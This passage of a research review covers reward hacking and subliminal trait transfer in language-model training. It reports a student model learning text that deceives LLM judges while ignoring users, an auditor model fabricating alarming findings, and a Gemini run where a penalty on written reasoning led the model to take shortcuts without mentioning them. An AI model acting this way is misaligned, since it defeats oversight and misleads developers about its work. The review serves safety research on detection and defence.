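$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

$R$ is the gain in gold score, and $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. The constant $\alpha$ sets how much each unit of $d$ helps at first, and $\beta$ (not the $\beta$ in DPO) sets how quickly that benefit shrinks. For best-of-n, the gain peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and returns to zero at twice that distance. If $\alpha$ were 1 and $\beta$ were 0.2, the gold score would peak when picking from about 1,400 answers, and picking from many more would lower it. Gao and colleagues fitted the best-of-n formula on up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

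Random error explains only part of this. Suppose a judge's score is the true quality plus independent noise, both normally distributed and equally variable. An answer that scores two points above average is then only one point better on average. Training the student toward higher scores still improves its answers, but by half as much as the scores rise. The gold score can fall only if the judge's errors depend on the kind of answer. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike those in the reward model's training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, the reward model will keep rewarding length after extra length has stopped helping.

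Larger reward models and more labels both raised the peak gold score. Reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. A student five times larger gained less because it started out better, but its gold score peaked at about the same distance from its starting point.

These experiments used models from the GPT-3 family, which are now very old. Gao and colleagues thought these models were too weak to actively manipulate a reward model, and warned that their formulas might not hold for models that could.

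### Fooling the gold standard too

Liu and colleagues repeated the design in 2026 with LLM judges. Their gold standard was gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model that reasons before answering. It scored about 164,000 examples from 0 to 9, and they trained Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters to predict those scores. Some of these judges gave a score immediately. Others, with up to 8 billion parameters, learned to imitate the gold standard's written reasoning before further training with GRPO.

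The judges then supplied the rewards for three students: Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B. Each reward was the probability-weighted average of the judge's possible scores, so it held much more information than a binary label. Training ran for up to 1,200 steps, during which the gold standard scored the students' answers to 1,000 new prompts.

All the students trained with non-reasoning judges hacked the reward. Most eventually got the maximum score of 9 from their own judge, while their gold scores fell. A larger judge raised the peak gold score and delayed the fall, but even the 14-billion-parameter judge did not prevent it.

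When the judges were reasoning models with four or eight billion parameters, the student's gold scores kept rising. They rose slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster, as one would expect when a rare but very successful behaviour spreads. On the scores alone, this would look like a success for scalable oversight, because a small judge trained a larger student to score well with a far larger evaluator.

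The researchers then read the outputs. Across more than 100 examples, Llama had consistently learned to write text that failed to do what the user asked but persuaded judges that it deserved a high score. The gold standard's instructions already included looking for answers crafted to win a high score and marking them down. Liu and colleagues rewrote the instructions several times to target this trick, but it still worked.

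It also worked on a public benchmark, the creative writing part of Arena-Hard-V2, where GPT-4.1 compares each model's answers with those of Gemini 2.0 Flash. The Llama student scored 89.6%, ahead of Gemini 2.5 at 85.2% and close to OpenAI's o3 at 92.4%. Its training had used neither this judge nor these questions. However, GPT-4.1 and gpt-oss-120b both come from OpenAI, so they may share weaknesses that another company's model would not have. The two Qwen students did much worse on the benchmark, and the Llama student scored only 39.1% on the benchmark's harder prompts.

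### Reasoning, rubrics and pairwise verdicts

Liu and colleagues varied the judges to find out what caused the difference. Agreement in the table is Krippendorff's alpha multiplied by 100, so 100 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

| Judge | Agreement with the gold standard | Students' results, scored by the gold standard |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Reward hacking |
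| 14B, no reasoning, with rubrics | 89.7 | Reward hacking |
| 4B, reasoning | 85.9 | High scores |
| 4B, reasoning, but not trained on the gold standard's reasoning | 85.1 | Reward hacking |
| 8B, long reasoning (982 tokens on average) | 89.3 | High scores |
| 8B, medium reasoning (200 tokens) | 86.0 | Better than with short reasoning, worse than with long |
| 8B, short reasoning (43 tokens) | 79.9 | Reward hacking |

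A judge's agreement before training poorly predicted the results of training students against it. The judge with the highest agreement produced students that hacked the reward, and two judges whose agreement differed by less than a point produced opposite results. Rubrics that the gold standard wrote for each prompt raised the 14-billion-parameter judge's agreement, but its students still hacked the reward.

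Liu and colleagues conclude that access to the gold standard's reasoning is essential, and they suggest that supervising a judge's reasoning in detail may be better than supervising its verdicts alone. A less comfortable explanation is that a judge that imitates the gold standard's reasoning may also learn its blind spots, so the same trick works on both. A judge trained on scores alone has blind spots of its own, and the gold standard catches students that exploit those. On this reading, "high scores" in the table means that the student found a weakness the two judges shared. The study can't separate the two explanations, because it measured success with one of the judges that the student fooled.

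Training on pairwise verdicts, the format closest to a binary preference label, produced the same pattern. An eight-billion-parameter judge picked the same answer as the gold standard 94.8% of the time with reasoning and 90.0% without. Each answer's reward was the share of the student's other answers that it beat. The student trained against the non-reasoning judge hacked the reward, and the one trained against the reasoning judge again learned to deceive. This time the deception also worked on the harder Arena-Hard prompts, where Llama scored 86.2% and o3 scored 86.8% after a correction for style. Without the correction, Llama scored 97.2% on the harder prompts and 99.2% on creative writing. Training took about six times as long as with single scores, so the researchers tried it with only one student model.

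Comparisons did better in *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning* (Rosu and Wang, 2026), an Anthropic study that trained a student, Claude Haiku 4.5, to investigate other models for hidden bad behaviour. Two rewards based on single investigations failed. One scored how concerning the findings were, and the other was a pass-or-fail verdict on targets in which the researchers had planted a behaviour. The student learned to manufacture alarming findings or to state conclusions it had not established.

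The rewards were harder to hack when a judge instead compared two investigations of the same target. The student scored 72.7 for audit quality, compared with 68.0 for the larger Claude Opus 4.6. The researchers also had to include targets with nothing to find, to keep the student from raising too many false alarms.

The two studies are compatible. Comparing two investigations of the same target removes the reward for simply sounding alarmed, because both can do that, but it doesn't protect against a trick that makes one answer beat another. Rosu and Wang also knew what they had planted, whereas Liu's judges had no such fact to check against.

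### Penalising what the judge can see

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it, or have another model read it, to catch cheating. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which developers accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to the written reasoning, so the student was penalised whenever its reasoning mentioned one.

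Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Open discussion of shortcuts, measured by the frequency of words associated with them, fell by 61%, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start of training to 36.4% at the end. If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, the number of unmentioned ones roughly quadrupled.

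Soubki's equation easily explains this. Mentioning a shortcut was associated with a lower reward, so mentions became rarer. Taking a shortcut without mentioning it was still rewarded, so that became more common. None of this required the model to plan to hide anything. In a comparable run where the training process no longer had access to the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the decline.

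The model mentioned cheating less often in its reasoning while its solutions showed more signs of it, so a developer who watched only the reasoning would have thought the training was working. Google gives the episode as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. The run was small and not part of a production model, so the exact figures may not hold elsewhere. Cheng also reports that Gemini models are better than OpenAI's at controlling what they write in their reasoning, which could make them quicker to learn not to mention cheating.

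### Fresh labels

A reward model goes wrong when the student's answers no longer resemble those it learned from, so developers can collect new labels on the student's latest answers and retrain it. Gao and colleagues estimated the benefit from their formula. Dividing the same total distance $d$ into $k$ rounds, with a new reward model for each, adds

$$\beta\, d \log k$$

to the final gold score. Ten rounds would add $2.3\,\beta d$. The benefit is largest where the decline was steepest, since $\beta$ measures the decline. The estimate assumes that $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay the same in every round and that the distances add up, and Gao and colleagues did not test it in training.

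Fresh labels can make an outdated reward model match the labeller's judgments again, but they can't correct the labeller's mistakes. In Liu's experiments, the judges read every new answer as the students wrote it, so the labels were always fresh, yet the students still hacked the judges. If the judge is flawed, the new labels therefore have to come from a different labeller.

### Staying close to the starting model

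A student that moves only a short way has less chance to find the judge's mistakes. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, work out how far it should go for a given number of labels. In their simplified model, answers have normally distributed quality, and the student's gain, in standard deviations of that quality, is at most

$$\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

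$K$ is the KL divergence the developer allows, $M$ is the number of comparisons, and $p$ is the share of possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Increasing $K$ helps until it reaches roughly $\log(pM)$. Beyond that, the student can gain nothing more from the labels and risks fitting errors.

Extra labels help little because the limit depends on the logarithm of the number of labels. With 300,000 comparisons and a $p$ of 1%, the limit is 4.17 standard deviations. Doubling the labels raises it to 4.33 and justifies an increase in $K$ of only about 0.7.

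To test the law, Aouad and colleagues used a gold reward model with 70 billion parameters and smaller ones with 0.6 to 4 billion, trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. The peak gain did grow very slowly with the number of labels, even when simulated noise made about a third of them wrong. A curve based on the square root of the logarithm fitted best in most settings, but a plain logarithm often fitted almost as well. They selected and reweighted existing answers without training a student, and their noise was random. A judge with a consistent bias could mislead the student well within the recommended distance.

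The KL penalty, the usual way to keep a student close to its starting model, has a poor record in training. Gao and colleagues found that it worked like stopping early, leaving the student closer to the starting model without improving the gold score at that distance. Liu and colleagues tried four penalty strengths with their largest non-reasoning judge, and the students hacked the judge every time. KL divergence is also a crude measure of safety, since a small, well-aimed change can substantially alter a model's behaviour. Stopping early works if the developer knows when the true score peaks, but finding that out requires a better evaluator than the judge.

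### Stronger judges and held-out evaluators

In both studies, larger judges allowed more real improvement before the decline. Making a judge reason takes more compute, and Liu and colleagues needed as many machines to run the reasoning judge as to train the student. Reasoning also gave little benefit without special training. When an ordinary Qwen3-4B served as a reasoning judge, its scores for the students rose quickly, but their gold-standard scores showed only limited improvement.

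A held-out evaluator is a second judge that plays no part in training. With one, every student that hacked a non-reasoning judge could be detected, because the gold score fell while the training score rose. A growing gap between the two scores is a useful warning that takes little compute. But when Llama learned a trick that worked on both judges, no gap appeared. The best held-out evaluator is therefore one that makes different mistakes from the training judge, even if another is more accurate on a benchmark. Developers also make the warning less reliable if they keep choosing the training run that the evaluator scores highest, because that selects for students that benefit from its mistakes too.

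Liu and colleagues suggest combining several judges or prompts, and training judges on the tricks that students discover. Combining judges makes hacking harder if a trick has to fool most of them. It will help less if the judges come from similar models, as the small gains from voting in Feng's consistency tests also suggest. Liu and colleagues tried something similar to training against known tricks with their instructions, which failed, but training changes the judge itself, so it might still work.

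### Reading the outputs

Only people found the deception in Liu's experiment, and they needed only about 100 outputs to do it. If a trick appears in 3% of a student's answers, a random sample of 100 has a 95% chance of containing at least one example. At 1%, the chance is 63%. Successful tricks spread slowly at first and then quickly, so a single audit halfway through a run may find nothing. It is safer to check small samples at regular intervals and extra samples whenever scores start to climb unusually fast. The highest-scoring answers deserve the most attention, because any mistake by the judge that training can exploit will show up there.

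Audits work only if the auditor can recognise what is wrong. Anyone could see that Llama had not done what the user asked. But even a careful expert can miss a false step in a proof or a rare drug interaction left out of a medical answer, just as the people watching the robotic hand missed that it was only hovering in front of its object. In these cases, the auditor needs something to check against, such as a reference answer, a test that can be run, or a problem with a planted flaw.

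## Whether labels pass on more than a judgement of quality

Even an auditor with a reference answer could miss some effects of a judge's labels. Suppose a judge must choose between two correctly formatted lists of random numbers. Neither list is better, so something other than quality decides the label, and an auditor would find nothing wrong with either list. In 2026, researchers tested whether a judge's preference for a particular animal could pass to a student through such labels.

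### Traits that pass through unrelated text

The idea that labels might pass on more than a judgement of quality comes from research on student models that imitate another model's text. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2026), in *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, describe subliminal learning, in which a student picks up a trait of the model that wrote its training data, even though the data have no visible connection to it. They gave GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, a system prompt (standing instructions placed before a conversation) saying that it loved owls, and had it continue sequences of numbers. They kept only responses that were plain lists of numbers and trained a fresh copy of the same model on 10,000 of them. The copy named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60% of the time, up from 12%. Numbers from a model without the owl instruction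 did not cause this shift.

Models can pick up bad behaviour from number sequences too. Training GPT-4.1 to write insecure code makes it misbehave much more broadly. Cloud and colleagues had a model trained this way write number sequences, removed 34 numbers with unpleasant associations, such as 666, and trained a student on the rest. The student gave misaligned answers to neutral questions almost 10% of the time, compared with 0% for ordinary GPT-4.1 and less than 1% for students of well-behaved teachers. When the training data were correct, harmless-looking solutions to school mathematics problems, the figure was about 8%.

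The student does not seem to infer the trait by reading the numbers. When the researchers put the same data in a prompt instead of training on them, the model's preferences did not change. A student built on a different model from its teacher's also did not reliably acquire the trait. The one exception was the pair GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, which reportedly started from the same parameters.

Cloud and colleagues prove a theorem that helps to explain why the starting point matters. The simplest case uses squared error. Suppose the teacher and student start with identical parameters, and some earlier training has moved the teacher's by a small amount $\Delta_T$. Let $J$ be the matrix that gives the effect of each parameter on each output for the training text. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about $J\Delta_T$, and a student that reduces the squared difference takes the first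 step

$$\Delta_S = \eta\, J^\top J\, \Delta_T$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate. The inner product of the two changes shows whether they point the same way:

$$\langle \Delta_S, \Delta_T \rangle = \eta\, \| J \Delta_T \|^2 \ge 0$$

A square cannot be negative, so imitating the teacher on any text moves the student towards the teacher or, at worst, at right angles to that direction. If the two models had started from different parameters, their matrices would differ, and the product would not have to be a square.

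The theorem covers only one small training step and sets no minimum size for the effect. The effect can also be fragile. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that it disappeared in open models when they trained all the parameters instead of a small adapter. It also tended to fade when the system prompt in the test differed from the one in training. One Qwen student named the wolf 50.4% of the time with matching prompts, up from 8.9%, but only 12.9% of the time when the test had no system prompt. Nief and colleagues could not examine OpenAI's models in the same way because the company does not publish the details of its fine-tuning service.

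### From written numbers to labels

A student model that imitates a teacher's text receives hundreds of bits per example, all from the teacher. Magistrali and colleagues tested whether a trait can also pass between models when the student writes all the text and the other model only labels it. Their student, Qwen 2.5 7B, had no instruction about animals and wrote five number sequences for each prompt. The judge was another copy of the same model, with a system prompt saying that it loved cats, lions or pandas. The researchers selected the judge's most and least preferred sequences from each set of five, then trained the student either with DPO on these pairs or to imitate the preferred sequences.

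Afterwards they asked the student multiple-choice questions about its favourite animal and recorded the probability it gave each option. They compared this student with a control student, whose judge had no favourite animal, and with a student trained on the same pairs with the labels reversed. If the labels carry the judge's preference, reversing them should push the student away from the animal. The table gives the shifts in preference points, a unit the paper bases on those probabilities.

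| | Cat | Lion | Panda |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, judge's labels compared with control | +5.47 | +9.51 | +0.29 |
| DPO, reversed labels compared with control | −7.87 | −3.73 | −1.07 |
| Gap between the two, first round of DPO | 13.34 | 13.24 | 1.36 |
| Gap, second round of DPO | 8.24 | 9.58 | 0.18 |
| Gap, first round of imitation | 1.22 | 2.26 | 1.35 |
| Gap, second round of imitation | 1.92 | 3.72 | 1.92 |

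For cats and lions, the labels moved the student in the expected direction, and reversing them moved it the other way. After DPO, the student trained on the judge's labels gave the animal a higher probability than the student trained on reversed labels did on 82% of questions for cats and 96% for lions, but only 52% for pandas, which is about chance. Magistrali and colleagues suspect that the judge's preferences before the experiment caused the difference, but they can't fully explain it.

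In the second round, the judge labelled new sequences written by each trained student. The gap widened for all three animals when the students imitated the preferred sequences, but narrowed for all three under DPO. So repeated labelling by the same judge can strengthen a hidden preference, but doesn't always.

### How close this is to ordinary labelling

Each of these labels held more information than an ordinary preference label. There are 20 ways to pick a best and a worst sequence out of five, so each choice can convey up to $\log_2 20 \approx 4.3$ bits. Over the 30,000 pairs used for DPO, that comes to at most 130,000 bits.

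The researchers also inferred the judge's choices from its internal probabilities, not from stated verdicts, and removed its ordinary preferences to isolate the animal's influence. A developer's labels would mix any such influence with everything else that affects a judge's choice, including quality.

Magistrali and colleagues also tried a setup closer to normal practice, in which the student wrote two sequences and the judge had to pick one. They still read the choice from the probabilities of the judge's first word, averaged over both orders. The transfer mostly disappeared. With an animal in the judge's system prompt, the student trained on the judge's labels favoured that animal more than the reversed student did on 0% of questions for cats, 12% for lions and 34% for pandas.

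Those figures would be near 50% if the labels had no effect, so 0% means that the labels had an effect in the wrong direction. Both cat students usually gave the cat a higher probability than the control student did, whichever way round the labels were. Results improved for two of the animals when the judge had itself been trained to have a strong preference. When that judge was also given the system prompt, lions reached 84% and pandas 62%, but cats only 2%. The paper's margins of error cover variation across the 50 test questions but not across training runs, so it is hard to tell how much of this pattern would recur if the training were repeated.

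The experiment shows that a judge's choices between a student's own answers can carry an unrelated preference. It provides much weaker evidence that ordinary written verdicts carry one.

### How a slight tilt adds up

Suppose a judge compares equally good lists and picks the one with larger numbers 51% of the time. In 100 labels, it picks the list with larger numbers an average of two more times than the other, a margin too small to distinguish from chance, which typically shifts it by about ten. In a million labels, the average margin is 20,000, while chance shifts it by only about 1,000. The average margin grows in proportion to the number of labels and the chance variation only with the square root of that number, so the two are equal at about 2,500 labels.

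Each of those labels holds about 0.0003 bits of information about the tilt, but a million of them hold up to 290 bits, more than the 208 bits in Morris and colleagues' 13 trained numbers.

That explains how a student could learn to write larger numbers, but not why it would start to favour lions. Making one answer more likely changes parameters that the student also uses for other things, so every update has side effects. Most differ from answer to answer and cancel out. But if the answers a judge prefers tend to share a side effect, such as making the word "lion" slightly more likely, that effect accumulates. Soubki's equation for hitchhiking traits describes the same process, except that here the trait need not be visible in the answers.

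A copy of the student is an especially risky judge here. If an instruction about lions makes the judge favour certain numbers, lions and those numbers are connected somewhere in its parameters. The student has nearly the same parameters, so reinforcing those numbers may affect what it says about lions.

### Scores from a single judge

In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Choi (2026) tested the idea in GRPO, using a judge's scores as the rewards. Two small students, Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen3-1.7B, wrote lists of either invented words or decimal numbers. The judge was the student's own base model, given a favourite animal by a system prompt or by fine-tuning. It scored each list by the log probability it gave the text, rather than with a written verdict or a binary label. Unlike Magistrali and colleagues, Kim and Choi used the judge's full score, and the part due to the animal made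 up only 0.4% to 4% of the judge's total effect.

A student's preferences also drift during training for reasons unrelated to which animal the judge prefers. Kim and Choi therefore trained students in pairs. Both students in a pair started with the same parameters and prompts, but one had a judge that preferred, say, otters and the other had a judge that preferred beavers. After 80 steps, they compared how far each student's preference had shifted between the two animals. The pairing was necessary because the shift common to both students varied 1.4 to 8.5 times as much as the difference between them.

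Kim and Choi tested 48 settings, combining two students, two kinds of list, two ways of giving the judge a preference and six pairs of animals. In 17 settings, the students diverged in the direction of their judges' preferences, by a standard under which about 5% of such findings should be false. One more setting narrowly missed that standard. Kim and Choi excluded two settings because the student too rarely wrote a valid list. They could not establish an effect in the rest, though there may have been one.

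The shifts were small. In a fairly typical case, the ratio between the probabilities of the two animals' names differed between the paired students by a factor of about 1.07. If one student were evenly split between otters and beavers, the other would favour otters by 51.7% to 48.3%. The researchers also sampled actual answers in 12 settings. The student's choice seemed to shift in two, but neither result remained statistically significant after they corrected for the number of tests.

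Kim and Choi traced this small effect to the part of the scores that the judges did not share. In two settings, they had both judges score every list, then trained students on only the part of the score that the judges had in common. The transfer disappeared, although the students changed as much overall as before. In the same two settings, replacing the judge's scores with a simple ranking of the eight answers made no detectable difference. A full set of consistent pairwise labels gives the same kind of ranking, which suggests that preference labels could carry a trait too, but Kim and Choi did not test this directly.

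### Four places where transfer can fail

To explain why some settings showed transfer and others did not, Kim and Choi divide the process into four stages.

The first is emission, which means the judge's preference has to affect its scores. This happened in 45 of the 46 retained settings. Judges of invented words favoured strings that shared letters with their animal's name. Judges of numbers favoured larger or smaller ones depending on the animal, but the direction did not follow the animal's actual size. Their preference for certain numbers mostly remained when the system prompt said the judge hated the animal instead of loving it. Much of the preference in the scores therefore reflected an association with the animal's name rather than an opinion about the animal.

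A judge's preference can affect its labels without passing to the student. It passes on only if the lists the judge favours also shift the student's preference in the same direction when the student becomes more likely to write them. If the match is poor, the student learns to write different lists, but its view of otters doesn't change.

In the third stage, transfer, these small pushes add up over many steps. The student's answers change as it trains, so an initial match can weaken or reverse. In other settings, a match appeared only during training.

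A higher probability for a name in a fixed test sentence changes what users see only if the increase extends to the forms of the name that the student would use in its answers. In one setting, the increase extended to the capitalised singular, the form that begins a direct answer. In another setting, there was twice as much transfer, but the increase did not extend to that form, and the student's choices stayed the same.

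### Rude and harsh judges

A preference for otters is harmless, so Kim and Choi repeated the experiment with judges whose system prompts said they loved being rude, harsh or persuasive. These were paired with judges whose prompts said they loved being polite, gentle or neutral, respectively. The students still wrote only invented words or numbers, and the test questions were about the students' own manner. The experiment covered 12 settings, with 40 pairs of students in each.

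Transfer appeared at some point during training in seven settings. It was present at the end in six, but in two of those six the student had moved away from its judge's disposition. The strongest case was a Qwen student whose judge favoured harshness. The student became more likely than its pair to describe itself as harsh, and this shift lasted from step 16 to the end of training.

Kim and Choi call this a safety risk in standard GRPO. The results show that the effect is not limited to animals, but it was again slight. In the three settings where the student's implied choice between two descriptions of itself moved with the judge, it moved by at most one percentage point. These tests also measured how a student describes itself, and a model that rates itself as slightly harsher may not treat users any differently. It is also unclear what would happen in a full-scale training run, which has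 far more steps for a tilt to build up, but also a reward for quality that pulls the student in other directions.

### Judges from another family

When Kim and Choi had the Qwen model judge the Llama student and the Llama model judge the Qwen student, none of the settings met their standard for transfer. None of 16 tests with larger, eight-billion-parameter judges met it either, including the half that used judges from the student's own family. The new judges' preferences still affected the scores they gave, but they favoured different lists from those the student's own model favoured. The correlation between the two sets of preferences was never above 0.12.

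The tests with the other family could have missed a small effect, because they used only eight pairs of students per setting, while every setting with established transfer had at least 16. But when the researchers pooled all the settings, the effect was clearly larger when the judge was the student's own model. This agrees with what Cloud and colleagues found for text and adds to the case against using a copy of the student as its judge.

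Using a judge from another model family does not fully protect against this. In *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026) selected 25,000 preference pairs from a set of 740,000 real ones, using an existing method and a small model with a system prompt describing a flattering or malicious assistant. The answers were ordinary text, and the labels were left unchanged. Earlier research with the method had found that the selected pairs looked unrelated to the system prompt. Training on the pairs with DPO still made all five student models more sycophantic or more misaligned, including four that were different from the model used to select the pairs.

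One likely reason for the difference is that ordinary text has tone, attitude and word choice, which all language models pick up in similar ways, while a list of numbers has few features that two unrelated models would both pick up. The experiment also shows that choosing which pairs to keep can bias a student model even if no labels are changed. Developers of large datasets, such as the one used for Skywork-Reward-V2, routinely discard many pairs. But Hu and colleagues selected their pairs on purpose, so their result does not show that ordinary filtering has this effect.

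### Looking for a hidden trait before training

A developer who cannot see a trait in the data may still be able to detect it. Hu and colleagues' method, SALVE, searches for a system prompt that would make a model behave as it would after training on the dataset. If the data came from a model that loves cats, the best-fitting prompt should include something about loving cats, and a person can read it before any student trains on the data.

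SALVE produced a prompt that named the animal in 18 of 20 runs on number sequences from models with a favourite animal. The best earlier method did so in 7 of 20 runs, and seven other methods never did. When the researchers mixed unrelated numbers into the data, SALVE began to name the animal at about the same concentration of original data at which students began to pick up the preference. SALVE was much less reliable when the researchers had given the teacher its preference by altering its internal activations instead of its instructions.

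SALVE also worked on the selected preference pairs. A language model read each recovered prompt and made five guesses about how the data would change a student, and another model checked the guesses against the real trait. For almost every student model, at least one of three runs scored highly, while runs on randomly chosen pairs nearly always scored close to zero. Some individual runs missed the trait, including a search for sycophancy with a Qwen model that found only an instruction to be friendly and playful, which scored 0. A developer would therefore want several runs, with more than one model, before trusting a result that shows no trait.

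A positive result from SALVE can also reveal that a trait is present in the data without showing that a student will acquire it. SALVE often identified the animal in data that barely changed the students trained on it. Its tests on preference data used pairs selected to carry a trait, rather than labels a judge gave to a student's own answers.

Kim and Choi propose checking the judge instead of the data. Before training, the developer has the student write a sample of answers and uses them to measure the first two stages: whether a given disposition changes the judge's scores, and whether the favoured answers would move the student. In the experiments with rude, harsh and persuasive judges, the three settings with the weakest match showed no transfer, and the other nine began to move in the predicted direction. But some later reversed, and the animal setting with the strongest match of all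 showed no established transfer. The check can flag a judge for closer inspection or replacement, but it can't predict the outcome of a particular run. It also covers only the dispositions the developer thinks to test.

Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Defence against the dark arts of distillation*, present a method that doesn't require anyone to name the trait. They train copies of one model on different datasets from the same teacher and compare how the parameters change. The skills needed vary between datasets, but a trait of the teacher should change the parameters in much the same way each time. They used this method to recover hidden animal preferences in a Qwen model without knowing what they were, and removed them with almost no loss of performance on the tasks. The method always finds some direction in the parameters, even when there is no trait, so someone still has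 to work out what the direction represents. They tested it on text that a teacher wrote, but in principle a developer could apply it to a judge by having the judge label several unrelated sets of prompts.

More familiar safeguards offer less protection. According to Kim and Choi, the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model does little, because the model can acquire the trait with very little drift. Checking a judge's average behaviour also does little, because the part of the score that all judges share is 10 to 100 times as large as the part that carries the trait. Looking inside the model has limits too. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) found no trace of the hidden animal in a model's activations as it processed the data. *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that some traits that could not be screened for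 before training could be detected afterwards, but no audit of the finished model detected one kind of trait.
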